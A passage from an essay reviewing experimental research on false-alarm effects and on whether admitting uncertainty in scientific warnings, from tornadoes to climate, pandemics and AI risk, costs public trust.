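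LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze, with advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt proved unnecessary. The study had 354 participants and found a moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Very high false alarm rates led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of a freeze improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

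False alarms probably do some harm, but far less than in Aesop's fable, where the villagers stopped believing the shepherd boy after a few of them. Many Americans say they still take shelter even though three in four tornado warnings are false. This weakens the argument for staying silent about a serious danger, because Roulston and Smith's case for holding back depended on how quickly people stop complying with warnings.

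### Why tornado warnings are a poor guide to global ones

A family in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year from the same agency. They soon find out whether each one was right, and taking shelter is little trouble. People rarely hear a new warning of nuclear winter, and checking a climate projection can take decades, so they may have no false alarm rate in mind for these risks.

People may instead judge scientists as a group, so that a failed forecast about oil smoke or influenza makes them doubt a warning about AI. None of these studies tested that. If people do, a false alarm in one field could do more damage than a false tornado warning, because it would reduce trust in researchers who had nothing to do with it.

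The false alarm rate should also be higher for unlikely catastrophes than for tornadoes, even if every warning is justified. The salting experiment suggests that people make worse decisions when the rate is very high, but its participants could learn from a long series of trials, which isn't possible with human extinction.

Finally, families decide for themselves whether to take shelter, but governments decide how many warheads to keep and how to regulate AI. A false alarm about a global danger may therefore do most of its damage through politicians and journalists. It can also change how scientists behave. The 1992 ozone backlash, for example, made NASA more reluctant to issue press releases. Measuring how many people take shelter would miss both effects.

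### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Lauren Howe and colleagues tested predictions of sea level rise on 1,174 American adults in a study published in 2019. Giesbrecht's *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* describes six versions of the message. Some participants read only the most likely rise, some also read the worst case, and some read both the best and worst cases. Each of these three forecasts came with or without a statement that storm surges made the full damage impossible to predict.

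Giving both the best and worst cases increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, one of them by 4.9 percentage points. Giving only the worst case did not help. The statement about storm surges canceled the benefit of the range, and Stanford News (2019) quotes the researchers warning that the gains "may be nullified" when scientists say that the full consequences cannot be quantified. Warnings of catastrophe likewise often give only the worst case or say that nobody knows how bad it could be.

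van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found a similar difference between numbers and vague words. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a range, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

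| What participants read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in the source, while the vague words lowered both. Across four experiments with 4,249 participants, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague words reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

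The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. This is better evidence than a test with a made-up article, though it involved an unemployment rate rather than a warning of disaster.

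Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Among 10,519 people, showing a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a second experiment, in Britain, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081. They trusted the forecast as much as people who saw no range, but they also thought it was no less certain.

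### Newer studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews still find that admitting uncertainty has, on average, almost no effect on trust or credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 found no significant effect, and most used fictitious situations with no real speaker. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) reviewed 43 articles and separated different kinds of uncertainty. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by only 0.09 standard deviations, and reporting disagreement among scientists lowered it by only 0.12.

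Admitting uncertainty can raise trust among some people and lower it among others, even when the average effect is near zero. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked Americans about their beliefs before showing them evidence about vaccines or extreme weather. A statement of uncertainty made people trust the evidence less when it agreed with their beliefs and more when it contradicted them. A climate scientist who admits doubt may therefore lose some trust among people who are already worried but gain some among skeptics, the people scientists most need to reach with a warning.

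Admitting doubt also helps if the scientist turns out to be wrong. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 800 people in which an invented health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. New evidence then overturned the announcement. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* cites a similar result for statements about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Both experiments concern reassurances that proved wrong, as happened at L'Aquila, but no participant had lost a relative as a result.

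### Schneider's choice between effective and honest

Scientists who can give a range face a less stark choice than Schneider described. A range takes only a few words, so it fits even in a short television interview, and the experiments suggest that including one reduces trust little, if at all. In *Dealing With Uncertain Futures*, Filler, Barkela and colleagues (2026) conclude from a review of research that ordinary people handle uncertainty best when it is expressed in numbers. Communicators often leave the numbers out, partly because they misunderstand what their audiences need.

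Trust is only part of what Schneider meant by being effective. He also wanted media coverage and public support for action, and most of these experiments measured neither. A reporter might still prefer the scientist who leaves out the range. The salting experiment did measure decisions, and the honest probability worked better than advice alone, but those decisions were about salting, not about giving up coal or nuclear weapons.

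The choice remains hard when the only honest range is too wide to be useful, as with early estimates of the smoke from a nuclear war or AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction. An honest scientist may have to say that nobody knows, and in several of these experiments statements like that lowered trust. Inventing a narrower range would sound better but overstate what anyone knows.
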